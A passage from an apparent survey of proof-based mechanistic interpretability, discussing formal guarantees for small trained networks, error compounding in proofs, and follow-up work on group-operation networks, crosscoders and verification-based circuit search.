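These are averages over the 151 models. The algebraic trick doubles the guarantee without changing the network or the basic explanation, so the 70.2% figure depends partly on the skill of whoever writes the proof and does not mean that the explanation is 70% correct.

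The guarantee varies with the quality of the explanation. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same kind, guarantees tended to be higher for models that fitted this assumption more closely. For the kind of proof with the clearest trend, closeness of fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

The main obstacle is that small errors multiply. When the researchers simplified several of the model's matrices separately, the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that the errors in many networks stay small for no reason that a short proof could express, and suggest that guarantees about typical cases might work better.

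*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) extends the approach to networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as rearrangements of four objects. The paper uses proofs to choose between rival explanations of these networks, and its new explanation gave higher guarantees from shorter proofs than earlier ones did.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to remove the need for a handwritten proof for each model. A crosscoder is a separately trained model that describes activations in many layers with one set of features. The paper shows how to turn a crosscoder into a proof by treating each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of a neuron's total feature input on average. A training penalty raised this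 to 80% but increased reconstruction error by about 20%. The resulting guarantees are meaningful within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification software to search for circuits. Its guarantees about the circuit's agreement with the network hold over continuous ranges of inputs or replacement values, including those that no one has sampled.
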